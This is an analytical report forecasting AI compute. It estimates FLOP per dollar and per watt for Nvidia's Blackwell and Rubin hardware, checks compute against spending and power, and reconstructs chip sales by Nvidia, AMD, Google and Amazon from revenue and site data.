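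*ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (MPAK, 2026) reports that analysts also expect a Rubin Ultra rack to cost about $21 million. At that price and the announced 5 exaFLOP/s of FP8, a dollar would buy 238 billion FLOP/s, 1.5 times what it buys in a Rubin rack at 2026 prices. This would match the trend for 2027, but the calculation assumes a four-die package and a 144-package rack, which may not ship that year.

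If FLOP per dollar grows 49% a year, it will be 4.9 times as high in 2030 as in 2026. The multiple is 3.4 at the low end of Epoch AI's interval and 7.6 at the high end, and it is 2.9 at Rahman's 30% a year. Epoch AI's interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting past data, so the range for 2030 should be wider.

### The cost path in AI 2027

AI 2027's compute forecast, written in April 2025, puts total cost of ownership per H100e at $50,000 in 2023, $40,000 in 2024, $25,000 in 2025, $20,000 in 2026 and $15,000 in 2027. At those prices, performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, just below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. Both rates use TPP as the measure of performance.

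AI 2027's cost figure seems to be closer to the price of a finished data centre than to a lifetime cost. Multiplying it by the chips expected in 2026 and 2027 gives most of the data-centre spending forecast for those years. Bernstein's capital cost per gigawatt is therefore the best comparison:

| Generation | Bernstein, capital cost per H100e | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | about $23,000 | $25,000 (2025) |
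| Rubin | about $21,000 | $15,000 (2027) |

The forecast was about right for Blackwell but looks about 40% too optimistic for Rubin. If the higher cost applied to every chip, the $1 trillion that AI 2027 expects the world to spend in 2027 would buy about 48 million H100e instead of the 60 million it forecasts. Cheaper chips from Google and Amazon would narrow the gap. Lower power use would too, because a gigawatt would then power more racks and each would carry less of the building's cost.

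### What could break the trend

Rising memory costs are the most immediate threat to gains in FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending on AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, with a range of 54% to 73% when all the component costs vary. Logic dies, the silicon that does the arithmetic, accounted for only 13%, so halving the cost of the logic needed for a given speed would cut component costs by only about 6%. Chip designers have kept adding memory while its price has risen, and Epoch AI attributes about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase in component spending between 2024 and 2025 to memory. Digital Today reports that Epoch AI expected memory's share to rise further in 2026 if supply tightened.

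The effect on buyers depends on Nvidia's margin. Bernstein's forecast rise in HBM4 prices adds about $10,500 to the cost of a Rubin package. If Nvidia passes on only that cost, the package sells for about $70,000. If Nvidia keeps a 75% margin on the extra memory, each added dollar of cost raises the price by four dollars, to a total of about $102,000, and Rubin's FP8 speed per dollar of chip price is only 1.5 times the B300's. Nvidia's guidance makes the lower price more likely for now, because it expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026 to 71% to 72% in the next quarter and 72% to 73% in the following fiscal year.

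A fall in margins would have the opposite effect. A buyer pays four times the production cost at a 75% margin and twice the cost at 50%. Competition that cut Nvidia's margin from 75% to 50% would therefore double FLOP per dollar without any improvement in the chips. That gain equals 1.7 years of the trend, but it can happen only once. Shilov noted that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, avoided an analyst's question about whether the company would accept lower margins to defend its market share against its customers' own chips.

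Google and Amazon already get more performance per dollar from their own accelerators than from Nvidia's, because they pay production cost plus a manufacturing partner's margin, which is smaller than Nvidia's. Epoch AI gives Google's TPU v6e 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, Amazon's Trainium2 4.4 times, and Nvidia's GB300 2.3 times. In the last quarter of 2025, about four-fifths of spending went to Blackwell racks. Moving a tenth of spending from the GB300 to chips about twice as cost-effective would raise average performance per dollar by about 10%. An outside customer would gain less, because Google adds its own margin when it sells or rents TPUs.

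Service life matters only for total cost of ownership, where it has a large effect. Epoch AI considers three to six years likely. At $108,000 per package, a Rubin server costs $18,000 per package per year over six years and $36,000 over three, so a chip retired after three years delivers half as much work per dollar of hardware as one used for six.

Recent rental prices support the longer chip life. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reported Kress's statement that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. Owners are unlikely to retire a chip soon if it rents for more in its fourth year than in its first. But this evidence comes from the chips' seller during a shortage, and rents could fall when supply catches up.

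The same shortage has made compute more expensive to rent. Rental rates for the B300 have risen by more than 60% since its launch, so a dollar now rents over 37% less time on one. For an AI company that rents its chips, FLOP per dollar can therefore fall even while it rises in Epoch AI's series, which uses purchase prices.

### The money check for 2026

The earlier money check (money × FLOP/s per dollar) needs one more factor, because only part of capital spending pays for accelerators:

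**most compute that money can buy = capital spending × share spent on accelerators × FLOP/s per dollar**

The share of spending that goes to AI servers depends on what the spending total includes. AI 2027 calculated that AI servers took 33% to 55% of four large technology companies' capital budgets in 2024, with Amazon the lowest and Microsoft the highest, and assumed 48% to 70% for 2025. Bernstein's figures give a higher share for a budget that covers only AI data centres, since racks cost $32.3 billion of the $47.3 billion per gigawatt, or 68%.

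AI 2027 forecast that the world would spend $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026, which is probably low, judging by Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $89 billion in the quarter that ended in July and $107.6 billion in the next, and its guidance for the quarter after that implies about $121 billion. Earlier and later results suggest first-quarter revenue of $51 billion to $89 billion, which would bring the fiscal year to roughly $370 billion to $410 billion. If racks are 68% of the cost of a data centre, Nvidia's customers alone are spending about $540 billion to $600 billion. That excludes sites filled with Google's and Amazon's chips.

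Buyers with $600 billion can spend about $410 billion on racks. Because racks include CPUs, memory and networking, the compute this buys is the rack spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar of server price, rather than chip price.

| What buyers choose | FP8 FLOP/s per dollar | Compute bought |
|---|---|---|
| All Blackwell Ultra | 90 billion | 19 million H100e |
| All Rubin, 2026 prices | 162 billion | 33 million H100e |
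| One-fifth Rubin by spending | 104 billion | 22 million H100e |

The last row is the most realistic. Rubin brought in almost nothing earlier in the year, but nearly a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its first quarter of production shipments. AI 2027 forecast that makers would produce 25 million H100e in 2026, slightly more than the budget here would buy. A somewhat larger budget, or some spending on Google's and Amazon's cheaper chips, would cover the difference.

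Using the wrong denominator has a much larger effect. Dividing the whole $600 billion by the B300's chip price gives 35 million H100e, almost twice the correct figure for an all-Blackwell year.

The planned spending also depends partly on Nvidia's guarantees for its customers and partners. Shilov reports that these could cost the company up to $118 billion, including $105 billion of credit support for one data-centre campus in Ohio. If Nvidia became less willing to provide such guarantees, some of the spending would disappear even if the chips were ready.

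In 2026, however, supply limited purchases more than money did. Kress said that demand still exceeded what Nvidia could supply, and the company was offering suppliers prepayments to expand. For a $600 billion budget, 22 million H100e is therefore a rough upper limit, and shipments are likely to fall below it if the factories cannot keep up.

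## Projecting FLOP per watt

Accelerator buyers need electricity as well as money, so forecasters estimate compute from gigawatts as well as from dollars. Converting gigawatts into compute requires a figure for FLOP/s per watt, which varies for the same chip depending on how much of the surrounding equipment's power is counted.

### Chip, rack and facility power

A chip's rated power, or thermal design power, is the level its maker specifies for planning electricity and cooling. NVIDIA warns that it doesn't predict what a chip draws under a real workload. Rack power adds the CPUs, memory and switches in the same cabinet. IT power adds the networking and storage outside the racks, and facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI estimates the steps for a GB200 rack:

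**facility power = rated chip power × 1.53 (rest of the server) × 1.14 (other IT equipment) × 1.4 (cooling and losses)**

The factors multiply to 2.44, so a one-gigawatt site can run about 410,000 chips rated at 1,000 watts, compared with 500,000 under the rule of doubling. The last factor is peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), which Epoch AI lowers from 1.4 to 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, whose sites are more efficient.

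Published site capacities often refer to IT power. For example, Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, at 946 megawatts of IT power, which would be about 1.3 gigawatts of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4.

### FP8 speed per watt

The table applies the factors of 1.14 and 1.4 to all four generations. The power of the server or rack comes from different sources:

- For the H100, Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies the chip's 700 watts by 1.82 to cover the rest of an eight-GPU server.
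- For GB300, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* (2026) gives 1,400 watts per package and 136 kilowatts per rack. Lenovo, which builds the racks, gives the same total, with 118 kilowatts cooled by liquid and 18 by air.
- For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's documentation rates the rack at 227 kilowatts, well above the 180 that its plan for a 100-megawatt site implies. The package's rating of 2.3 kilowatts comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.
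- For Rubin Ultra, the 600 kilowatts and 5 exaFLOP/s are the figures Nvidia announced in March 2025.

| | H100 | GB300 | Vera Rubin | Rubin Ultra, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated chip power, kW | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.3 | not announced |
| Server or rack power per package, kW | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Facility power per package, kW | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| FP8 teraFLOP/s per watt of chip power | 2.8 | 3.6 | 7.6 | – |
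| FP8 teraFLOP/s per watt of rack power | 1.6 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| FP8 teraFLOP/s per watt of facility power | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| H100e per gigawatt of facility power | 0.5 million | 0.8 million | 1.8 million | 2.6 million |

Nvidia's data sheets give a sparse FP8 figure for the GB300 rack (720 petaFLOP/s) but a dense one for Vera Rubin (1,260 petaFLOP/s), so dividing the printed numbers understates Rubin's gain by half.

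The facility figures are 30% to 45% higher than those used earlier for total cost of ownership because they assume that every component draws its rated power at once, but the ratios between generations are nearly the same in both sets.

NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin packages with a combined 700 exaFLOP/s of FP8, or 7 teraFLOP/s per watt, twice the figure in the table. But racks rated at 227 kilowatts would need 126 megawatts for that many packages, not counting cooling. The plan relies on MaxLPS, a combination of site design and software that keeps racks below their rated power and moves spare power between them.

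Nvidia has some evidence that running chips below their rated power works for inference. Tom's Hardware reports that on DeepSeek-R1, a GB300 package needed about 1,000 watts instead of 1,400 and the rack 101 kilowatts instead of 136, with no loss of delivered performance. But Nvidia says training leaves less headroom, and a chip held well below its rated power probably can't sustain its peak speed on heavy arithmetic. The figure of 7 therefore combines full speed with reduced power. Tom's Hardware concluded that Nvidia had estimated rather than measured the site's performance.

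Two other site plans fall in between. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows 5 megawatts for 1,152 packages, or 4.3 kilowatts each, and Bernstein's estimate works out to 3.9 kilowatts. These power figures imply 4.0 and 4.5 teraFLOP/s per watt, so about 4 is a reasonable assumption for a new Rubin site.

### Where the gains come from

From the H100 to the GB300, FP8 speed per watt of rack power rose 1.7-fold, the product of a 1.26-fold gain from the chip and a 1.35-fold gain from the system around it. The system gain came from lower overhead, since the rest of the rack adds 35% to the chips' rated power in GB300, compared with 82% in an H100 server. A forecast based on chip ratings alone would miss more than half of the improvement.

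The gain in FLOP per watt from GB300 to Vera Rubin depends almost entirely on the number format. Rack power rose 1.67-fold, and each gain in the table is the dense speed gain divided by that increase.

| Format | GB300 rack, petaFLOP/s | Vera Rubin rack, petaFLOP/s | Speed gain | Gain per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 180 | 288 | 1.6 | 0.96 |
| FP8 | 360 | 1,260 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| FP4 | 1,080 | 2,520 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

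According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia doubled the width of the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, for FP4 and FP8 but left it unchanged for FP16, because the company expects most training and inference to move to the shorter formats.

The new manufacturing process mainly provides more transistors. Rubin has 336 billion on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, and Blackwell has 208 billion, according to TechRadar (2024). That is a 1.6-fold increase, the same as the rise in FP16 speed. Of the 3.5-fold gain in FP8 speed, the process and higher clock speeds therefore account for a factor of roughly 1.6, and wider circuits for the remaining factor of 2.2. In FLOP per watt, the extra power cancels the 1.6-fold gain. The split is approximate because the wider circuits also use some of the new transistors, and part of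 the extra power goes to faster memory and links.

Nvidia reportedly rated Rubin at 1.8 kilowatts before raising the rating to 2.3, while the announced FLOP/s hardly changed. The late increase cut FP8 FLOP/s per watt by about a fifth. A forecaster who had combined the roadmap speed with the earlier rating would have predicted the speed correctly but underestimated the power.

### The roadmap against the long-run trend

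FLOP per watt has grown about 40% a year over the long run in Epoch AI's data on leading hardware. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) put the H100 among the leaders at 1.4 teraFLOP/s of FP16 per watt, and its *AI energy use*, updated in 2026, still gives roughly 40%. An older Epoch AI analysis of 32-bit speed found that the efficiency of GPUs used for machine learning doubled every three years, or 26% a year.

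About four years separate the H100 from Rubin. At 40% a year, efficiency should have risen 3.8-fold. The gains per watt of rated chip power were:

- 1.2-fold at FP16, or 5% a year
- 2.7-fold at FP8, or 28% a year
- 5.4-fold if the H100 runs FP8 and Rubin runs dense FP4, or 52% a year

On Nvidia's roadmap, FLOP per watt grows more slowly than the 40% annual trend at a fixed number format, and faster only when the format also gets shorter. Per watt of rack power, FP8 efficiency rose 38% a year, almost exactly on trend, because of the lower overhead of racks.

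Rubin Ultra would beat the trend, with 1.5 times Rubin's efficiency after one year, but this relies on a doubtful figure of 600 kilowatts for its rack. The two chips have the same speed per die, yet Rubin's rack draws 1.58 kilowatts per die, while Rubin Ultra's 576-die rack would draw only 1.04. Nvidia hasn't explained how it would save a third of the power, and the 600-kilowatt figure predates the reported increase in Rubin's power rating. If Rubin Ultra's dies drew as much power as Rubin's, its rack would need about 900 kilowatts and would be no more efficient than Rubin's.

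More recent reports don't settle this. After Nvidia's March 2026 conference, heise online's *Kyber Rack* repeated the figure of 5 exaFLOP/s for 144 packages. In November 2026, *Только одна стойка ускорителей Nvidia Kyber Ultra NVL576 будет потреблять 600 кВт* still gave 600 kilowatts, but it attributed the old speed to a rack of 576 accelerators, so it seems to mix the 2025 announcement with the newer system of the same name. A cautious forecast for 2027 therefore assumes the same FLOP per watt as Rubin.

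Extending the table's 3.5 teraFLOP/s per watt of facility power to 2030 gives about 9 teraFLOP/s per watt at 28% annual growth and about 13 at 40%. If FP8 speed per watt instead grew as slowly as FP16 has, it would reach only 4.3. That could happen if Nvidia stops widening its FP8 circuits, for example because customers have moved to FP4, but a forecast in FP8 would then understate what the chips can do.

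### The power check

The power check multiplies available power by FLOP/s per watt, and both should be measured for the whole facility. The calculation can also be reversed to estimate the power needed for the roughly 22 million H100e that $600 billion bought in the 2026 money check. The Blackwell share of 15 million needs about 18 gigawatts and the Rubin share of nearly 7 million needs about 4, for a total of 22 gigawatts at rated power, or about 16 with Bernstein's lower figures. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of facility power typically costs $30 billion to build and fill, so $600 billion pays for a similar amount, 20 gigawatts.

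Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. If data centers cannot come online fast enough, delivered chips wait in storage. A forecast of running compute therefore has to use whichever is lower, the compute that spending can buy or the compute that available power can run.

Some developers avoid slow grid connections by generating power on site. The International Energy Agency (IEA) finds that reliable gas supply requires building 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, so one gigawatt of turbines supports only 0.6 to 0.77 gigawatts of load. The IEA's satellite images show that about a fifth of these on-site projects in the United States have started land clearing or construction.

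The check limits peak FLOP/s in use, so installed compute can exceed its result, for example in an inference fleet that rarely reaches its rated power. NVIDIA says that MaxLPS lets an operator fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget, but they can't all run at full power at once.

### Gigawatts and H100-equivalents

The compute forecast in *Europe 2031*, a 2026 scenario about European AI policy, puts China's share of world AI compute at 11.5% in gigawatts but about 5% in H100e. Both figures can describe the same fleet if Chinese chips do less compute per watt. These shares imply that China's compute per watt is 5 ÷ 11.5, or 0.43 times the world average, while everyone else's is 95 ÷ 88.5, or 1.07 times the average. Chinese hardware would therefore deliver about 40% as much compute per watt as hardware elsewhere.

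Data on one site fit this. Epoch AI lists Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 150 megawatts in February 2026, which is 16% of Colossus 2's power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives its compute as 7% of Colossus 2's. Its compute per watt is therefore 0.44 times Colossus 2's, assuming the site had not grown by the November comparison. The national shares also rest on Epoch AI's data, so this is not independent confirmation.

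Sites in the same country can also differ widely in compute per megawatt. Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, held Epoch AI's power record in August 2024 at 237 megawatts of IT power, with about 80,000 H100e. Six months later, Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100e on 278 megawatts, which was about 2.5 times the compute on about 17% more power.

The power of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while Epoch AI finds that its compute has doubled every seven. Those rates are 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold a year, which implies that compute per watt has risen by about 43% a year, close to the long-run trend. Gigawatts are useful for questions about grids and permits, but forecasting compute also requires knowing which chips the power will run.

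### Projections of AI power for 2030

Published projections for 2030 differ partly because they measure different things. Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026) starts from about 2.3 gigawatts of "AI-focused" capacity in July 2026. *Europe 2031* starts from about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026. The IEA counts electricity used, in terawatt-hours, by all data centres, not only those for AI.

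| Projection | Start | End | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Research | 2.3 GW, July 2026 | 150 GW, 2030 | AI-focused data centres |
| *Europe 2031* | about 30 GW, start of 2026 | about 370 GW, 2031 | all AI compute |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | – | 435 GW, 2030 | all AI compute |
| IEA | 485 TWh in 2025 (55 GW on average) | 950 TWh in 2030 (108 GW on average) | electricity used by all data centres |

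Structure Research's starting figure is too low to include every AI site in operation. By June 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, the Amazon site in New Carlisle that Anthropic uses at 910, Meta's Prometheus at 339 and a Microsoft site in Atlanta at 321, for a total of 2.5 gigawatts. Structure Research builds its total from 14 company trackers and a group of 38 smaller cloud and government-backed operators, and it doesn't say in its announcement what qualifies as AI-focused.

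The starting point matters most for growth rates. Reaching 150 gigawatts is a 66-fold increase from 2.3 gigawatts but only a fivefold increase from 30. Applying the 66-fold growth to a 30-gigawatt base would give almost 2,000 gigawatts, more than half of the IEA's projection for the world's average electricity demand in 2030.

Epoch AI's figure of 30 gigawatts is the rated power of every chip sold multiplied by 2.5, which is what the chips would draw if they were all installed and running at full power. Actual consumption is lower. The Decoder reported more than 10 gigawatts for the stock of chips in January 2026, which is consistent with Epoch AI's figure if the lower number covers the chips alone.

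*Europe 2031* expects growth in AI power to slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of limits on the lithography machines that print advanced chips. Dividing its 2031 figure of 370 gigawatts by 1.25 gives about 300 gigawatts in 2030. The IEA's projection of 950 terawatt-hours for all data centres would run 300 gigawatts at only 36% of capacity, even if AI used all of it. Idle chips and low loads could explain a small part of the gap, but the two projections can't both be right.

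Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, and the capacity of the large new sites the IEA tracks by satellite more than tripled in 18 months. The IEA's central projection has growth in AI-focused electricity use slowing to 25% a year because of shortages of equipment, grid connections and chips, so that use triples between 2025 and 2030. If efficiency improves 40% a year, that would allow AI compute in use to grow about 16-fold over the five years, compared with 98-fold if compute grew 2.5-fold a year.

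## Adding up Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon

A forecaster has to count the chips that makers supply, even though budgets and electricity limit how much compute buyers can use. No maker publishes a full count, so Epoch AI starts from the closest disclosed figure for each, which is revenue for Nvidia and AMD, a supplier's revenue for Google, and a number of chips for Amazon.

### Nvidia and AMD

For Nvidia, Epoch AI works backwards from sales:

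**units of a chip = compute revenue × share from hardware × that chip's share ÷ average price**

Nvidia splits its data-centre revenue into compute and networking each quarter, and compute has made up 80% to 85% of it in recent years. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of compute revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. Nvidia gives no regular breakdown by chip, so each chip's share comes from remarks on earnings calls, such as the statement that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the quarter ending in April 2025.

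The last step is to divide revenue by the price per chip. In Epoch AI's table, Nvidia sold $23.3 billion of B300s in the third quarter of 2025. At $43,000 each, that is about 540,000 packages, or 1.4 million H100e. The same calculation gives a rough figure for the quarter that ended in July 2026, the last one without Rubin sales. If 82% of Nvidia's $89 billion of data-centre revenue was compute and every chip was a B300 at the 2025 price, Nvidia sold about 1.6 million packages, or 4.2 million H100e. Higher prices in 2026 would lower that number.

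Nvidia's disclosures can be used to check Epoch AI's model. Huang counted four million Hopper GPUs sold outside China and six million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025. He was counting Blackwell dies, two to a package, so the Blackwell figure is three million packages. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwell packages, about 15% too few Blackwells. Rounding can't explain the gap, because 2.54 million packages hold only about five million dies.

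Epoch AI suggests that it may have credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, which would explain the first error and part of the second. Moving 300,000 Hoppers' worth of revenue, roughly $8 billion, to Blackwell adds about 210,000 packages, a little under half of the shortfall. Epoch AI's price estimates may also be too high. For price alone to close the whole gap, the average Blackwell would have to cost about $33,000, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the B200, instead of $39,000. The model uses the prices of chips sold in racks, but Nvidia also sold an unknown number of cheaper versions.

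The Hopper match is weaker evidence for the method than the Blackwell comparison, because Epoch AI adjusted its model after comparing it with Nvidia's Hopper figure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 its staff fixed a bug in the Nvidia code, found that the corrected model estimated more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, and raised the assumed prices slightly. The 15% error for Blackwell is small next to the uncertainty for other makers.

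Estimating AMD's chip sales takes an extra step, because the company reports revenue from its Instinct accelerators together with its server CPUs. AMD disclosed that Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated the accelerators' share of data-centre revenue for each quarter. The estimate was 25–40% for the second quarter, when export controls blocked a chip designed for China, and 40–53% for the third. Dividing the estimated accelerator revenue by prices of $10,000 to $30,000, depending on the model, gives about 114,000 chips for the third quarter.

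### Google's TPUs

Google buys most of its TPUs from Broadcom, which turns Google's design into a finished chip and orders the production from TSMC. Broadcom reports its revenue from AI chips, so the calculation starts there:

**TPUs = Broadcom's AI chip revenue × share from custom processors × Google's share ÷ price per TPU**

Broadcom had about $20 billion in AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. About 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom processors and the rest from networking. Google accounted for roughly $12 billion of the custom processor revenue. Epoch AI estimates the price of each TPU by adding Broadcom's gross margin, which it puts at around 60%, to the cost of making the chip. A TPUv7 (Ironwood) costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make, so Google pays about $12,000. Google pays about $4,100 for the smaller TPU v6e.

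The mix of TPU generations is a large source of error. The $12 billion would buy 2.9 million TPU v6e chips (2.7 million H100e) or one million TPUv7s (2.3 million H100e). It would buy 4.4 million of the older v5e chips, but they would provide only 0.9 million H100e. The January 2026 revision assumed faster switches to new generations, which raised Epoch AI's estimate of TPU compute by 36% but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%.

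Broadcom's revenue supports Epoch AI's estimate that the company shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* gives AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion for the quarter that ended in early August and guidance of $21.7 billion for the next one. Weighting these figures to match July through September gives about $20 billion. If networking made up 40% of that and Google's designs made up 85% of the rest, as Epoch AI assumed for an earlier quarter, TPUs generated about $10 billion, or $12,800 each. That is slightly more than the price of a TPUv7, as expected with some newer chips included.

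The method is getting harder to apply. Broadcom now also ships custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, so Google's share is less certain than when it was nearly the only large customer. Broadcom also sells whole racks. According to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*, Anthropic is buying 400,000 Ironwood TPUs in finished racks worth about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Dividing that sum by the $12,000 chip price would give 830,000 TPUs. Some future TPUs will come through MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, and will not appear in Broadcom's revenue.

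### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon reports no Trainium revenue that could be divided in the same way, so Epoch AI first counted the chips through data centres. Using satellite images and company statements, it estimated that two campuses built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about 1.03 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. It then assumed that these sites held 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips, and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips. Dividing the 1.03 million by both shares gave a median estimate of 1.9 million Trainium2 chips in total, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million.

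After weighing this against analysts' reports, Epoch AI published an estimate of about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. In notes to its January data, it was relatively confident that the total exceeded two million. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that just over 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI's estimate was about 1.8 times that figure, probably because the two campuses held about three-quarters of all Trainium2 chips, a larger share than it had assumed. The count at those sites may have been right, and most of the error came from the assumptions used to scale it up to the whole fleet.

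Epoch AI has since projected about 390,000 Trainium chips for the first quarter of 2026, based on growth of 17% a quarter through 2025. If they were all Trainium2s, they would provide 0.26 million H100e, but the total could be higher because Amazon has begun replacing the Trainium2 with the faster Trainium3.

### Sales and shares

The table shows estimates for the third quarter of 2025, the latest quarter that Epoch AI's table covers in full for every maker. It also shows the most recent estimate for each maker. The Amazon row uses the corrected count.

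| Maker | Chips, Q3 2025 | H100e, Q3 2025 | Share of H100e | Most recent estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.03 million | 2.37 million | 64% | about 4.2 million H100e, quarter to July 2026 |
| Google | 0.78 million | 0.80 million | 22% | 2 million H100e, Q3 2026 |
| AMD | 0.11 million | 0.20 million | 5% | – |
| Amazon | 0.29 million | 0.20 million | 5% | 0.26 million H100e, Q1 2026 |
| Huawei | 0.20 million | 0.13 million | 4% | – |

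Nvidia accounted for 43% of the chips but 64% of the compute. TPU compute rose 2.5-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, the same rate as Epoch AI's estimate for the whole market, so Google's share has probably stayed at a little over a fifth. These shares depend on the FP8 conversion rule, which Epoch AI considers most accurate for training.

Huawei's figures are the least certain. Estimates for its Ascend chips in 2025 range from 200,000 (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI prefers the higher figure because it is more detailed, and converts it to 530,000 H100e. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese maker, sold about 110,000 of its main chip in 2025, but each counts as only a quarter of an H100. Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several startups also make accelerators. Epoch AI does not track these and believes they account for less than 10% of the world's compute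 in total.

### Roadmaps of the other makers

The table compares announced chips from AMD, Google and Amazon with Nvidia's Rubin, using the same FP8 rule. Speeds are in petaFLOP/s per package.

| Chip | Date | FP8 peak | H100e | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 288 GB |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 19.4 | 9.8 | 432 GB |
| AMD MI500 series | 2027 | – | – | – |
| Google TPUv7 (Ironwood) | 2025 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 192 GB |
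| Google TPU 8i, for inference | 2026 | – | – | 288 GB |
| Google TPU 8t, for training | announced 2026 | about 6.3, derived | 3.2 | about 210 GB |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 96 GB |
| Amazon Trainium3 | December 2025 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 144 GB |
| Amazon Trainium4 | – | about 7.6, derived | 3.8 | – |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 17.5 | 8.8 | 288 GB |

The MI455X speed is AMD's announced figure for its Helios rack, 1.4 exaFLOP/s, divided by the rack's 72 packages. On paper the chip is 11% faster than Rubin and has 50% more memory, so AMD's small share comes from low volume. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reported that Oracle planned a first deployment of 50,000 chips from this series, starting in the third quarter of 2026. That deployment alone would equal about 490,000 H100e, more than twice what AMD sold to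 all its customers in the third quarter of 2025.

The TPU 8t figure comes from StorageReview's numbers for a 9,600-chip pod, which reaches 121 exaFLOP/s at FP4, and it assumes FP8 runs at half that speed. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, claims the 8i's performance is at least comparable to Rubin's, but a forecaster needs a FLOP figure to use that claim. The Trainium4 figure is three times Trainium3's FP8 speed, based on the gain Amazon announced in December 2025.

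News reports about these roadmaps conflict. daily.dev summarised an article that attributed the 8i to MediaTek and placed both new TPUs in late 2027. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom began production shipments of the 8i in the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026. Broadcom's statement that it is already shipping the chip is the better evidence.

Few FP8 figures exist for chips due after 2026. A forecaster can start from each maker's latest chip and assume that speed grows 1.6-fold a year, the long-run rate. But Google and Amazon build smaller packages and more of them, so their speed per package is a poor guide to how much compute they will supply.

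### Adding the same compute twice

Companies usually announce large compute deals in gigawatts, and several announcements may describe the same capacity. Four reports from 2026 concern chips for Anthropic and OpenAI:

- Anthropic will have access to up to a million TPUs and more than a gigawatt in 2026 (The Next Web).
- Anthropic has committed to 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs starting in 2027 (Tom's Hardware).
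- Broadcom expects to supply 5 gigawatts to Anthropic in 2027 and another 10 in 2028, and has "line of sight" to more than 5 for OpenAI in its 2028 fiscal year (Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026*).
- Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, plan to enable more than 20 gigawatts for the two developers by the end of 2028 (CRN).

Adding up all the figures for after 2026 gives 43.5 gigawatts, but the real total is probably about 20 because the figures seem to overlap. Broadcom's expected deliveries of 5, 10 and 5 gigawatts add up to 20, which matches the financing plan, and the 3.5 gigawatts are presumably part of the first 5. It is also unclear whether these gigawatts cover only the chips or also the servers and cooling. A TPUv7 has a rated power of 960 watts, so a million of them draw about one gigawatt on their own and roughly two with servers and cooling.

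Some announcements describe options, and others are only targets. Anthropic's deal is for "up to" a million TPUs. Tom's Hardware reported that Meta might rent 500,000 to 800,000 TPUs by 2027 if initial tests go well. Targets may not be met. In late 2024, Intel expected to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 accelerators in 2025. According to Epoch AI, Intel then seems to have stopped reporting Gaudi revenue, and it wrote off $361 million of related inventory in mid-2025. A cautious forecaster counts signed orders in full and weights options by their probability.

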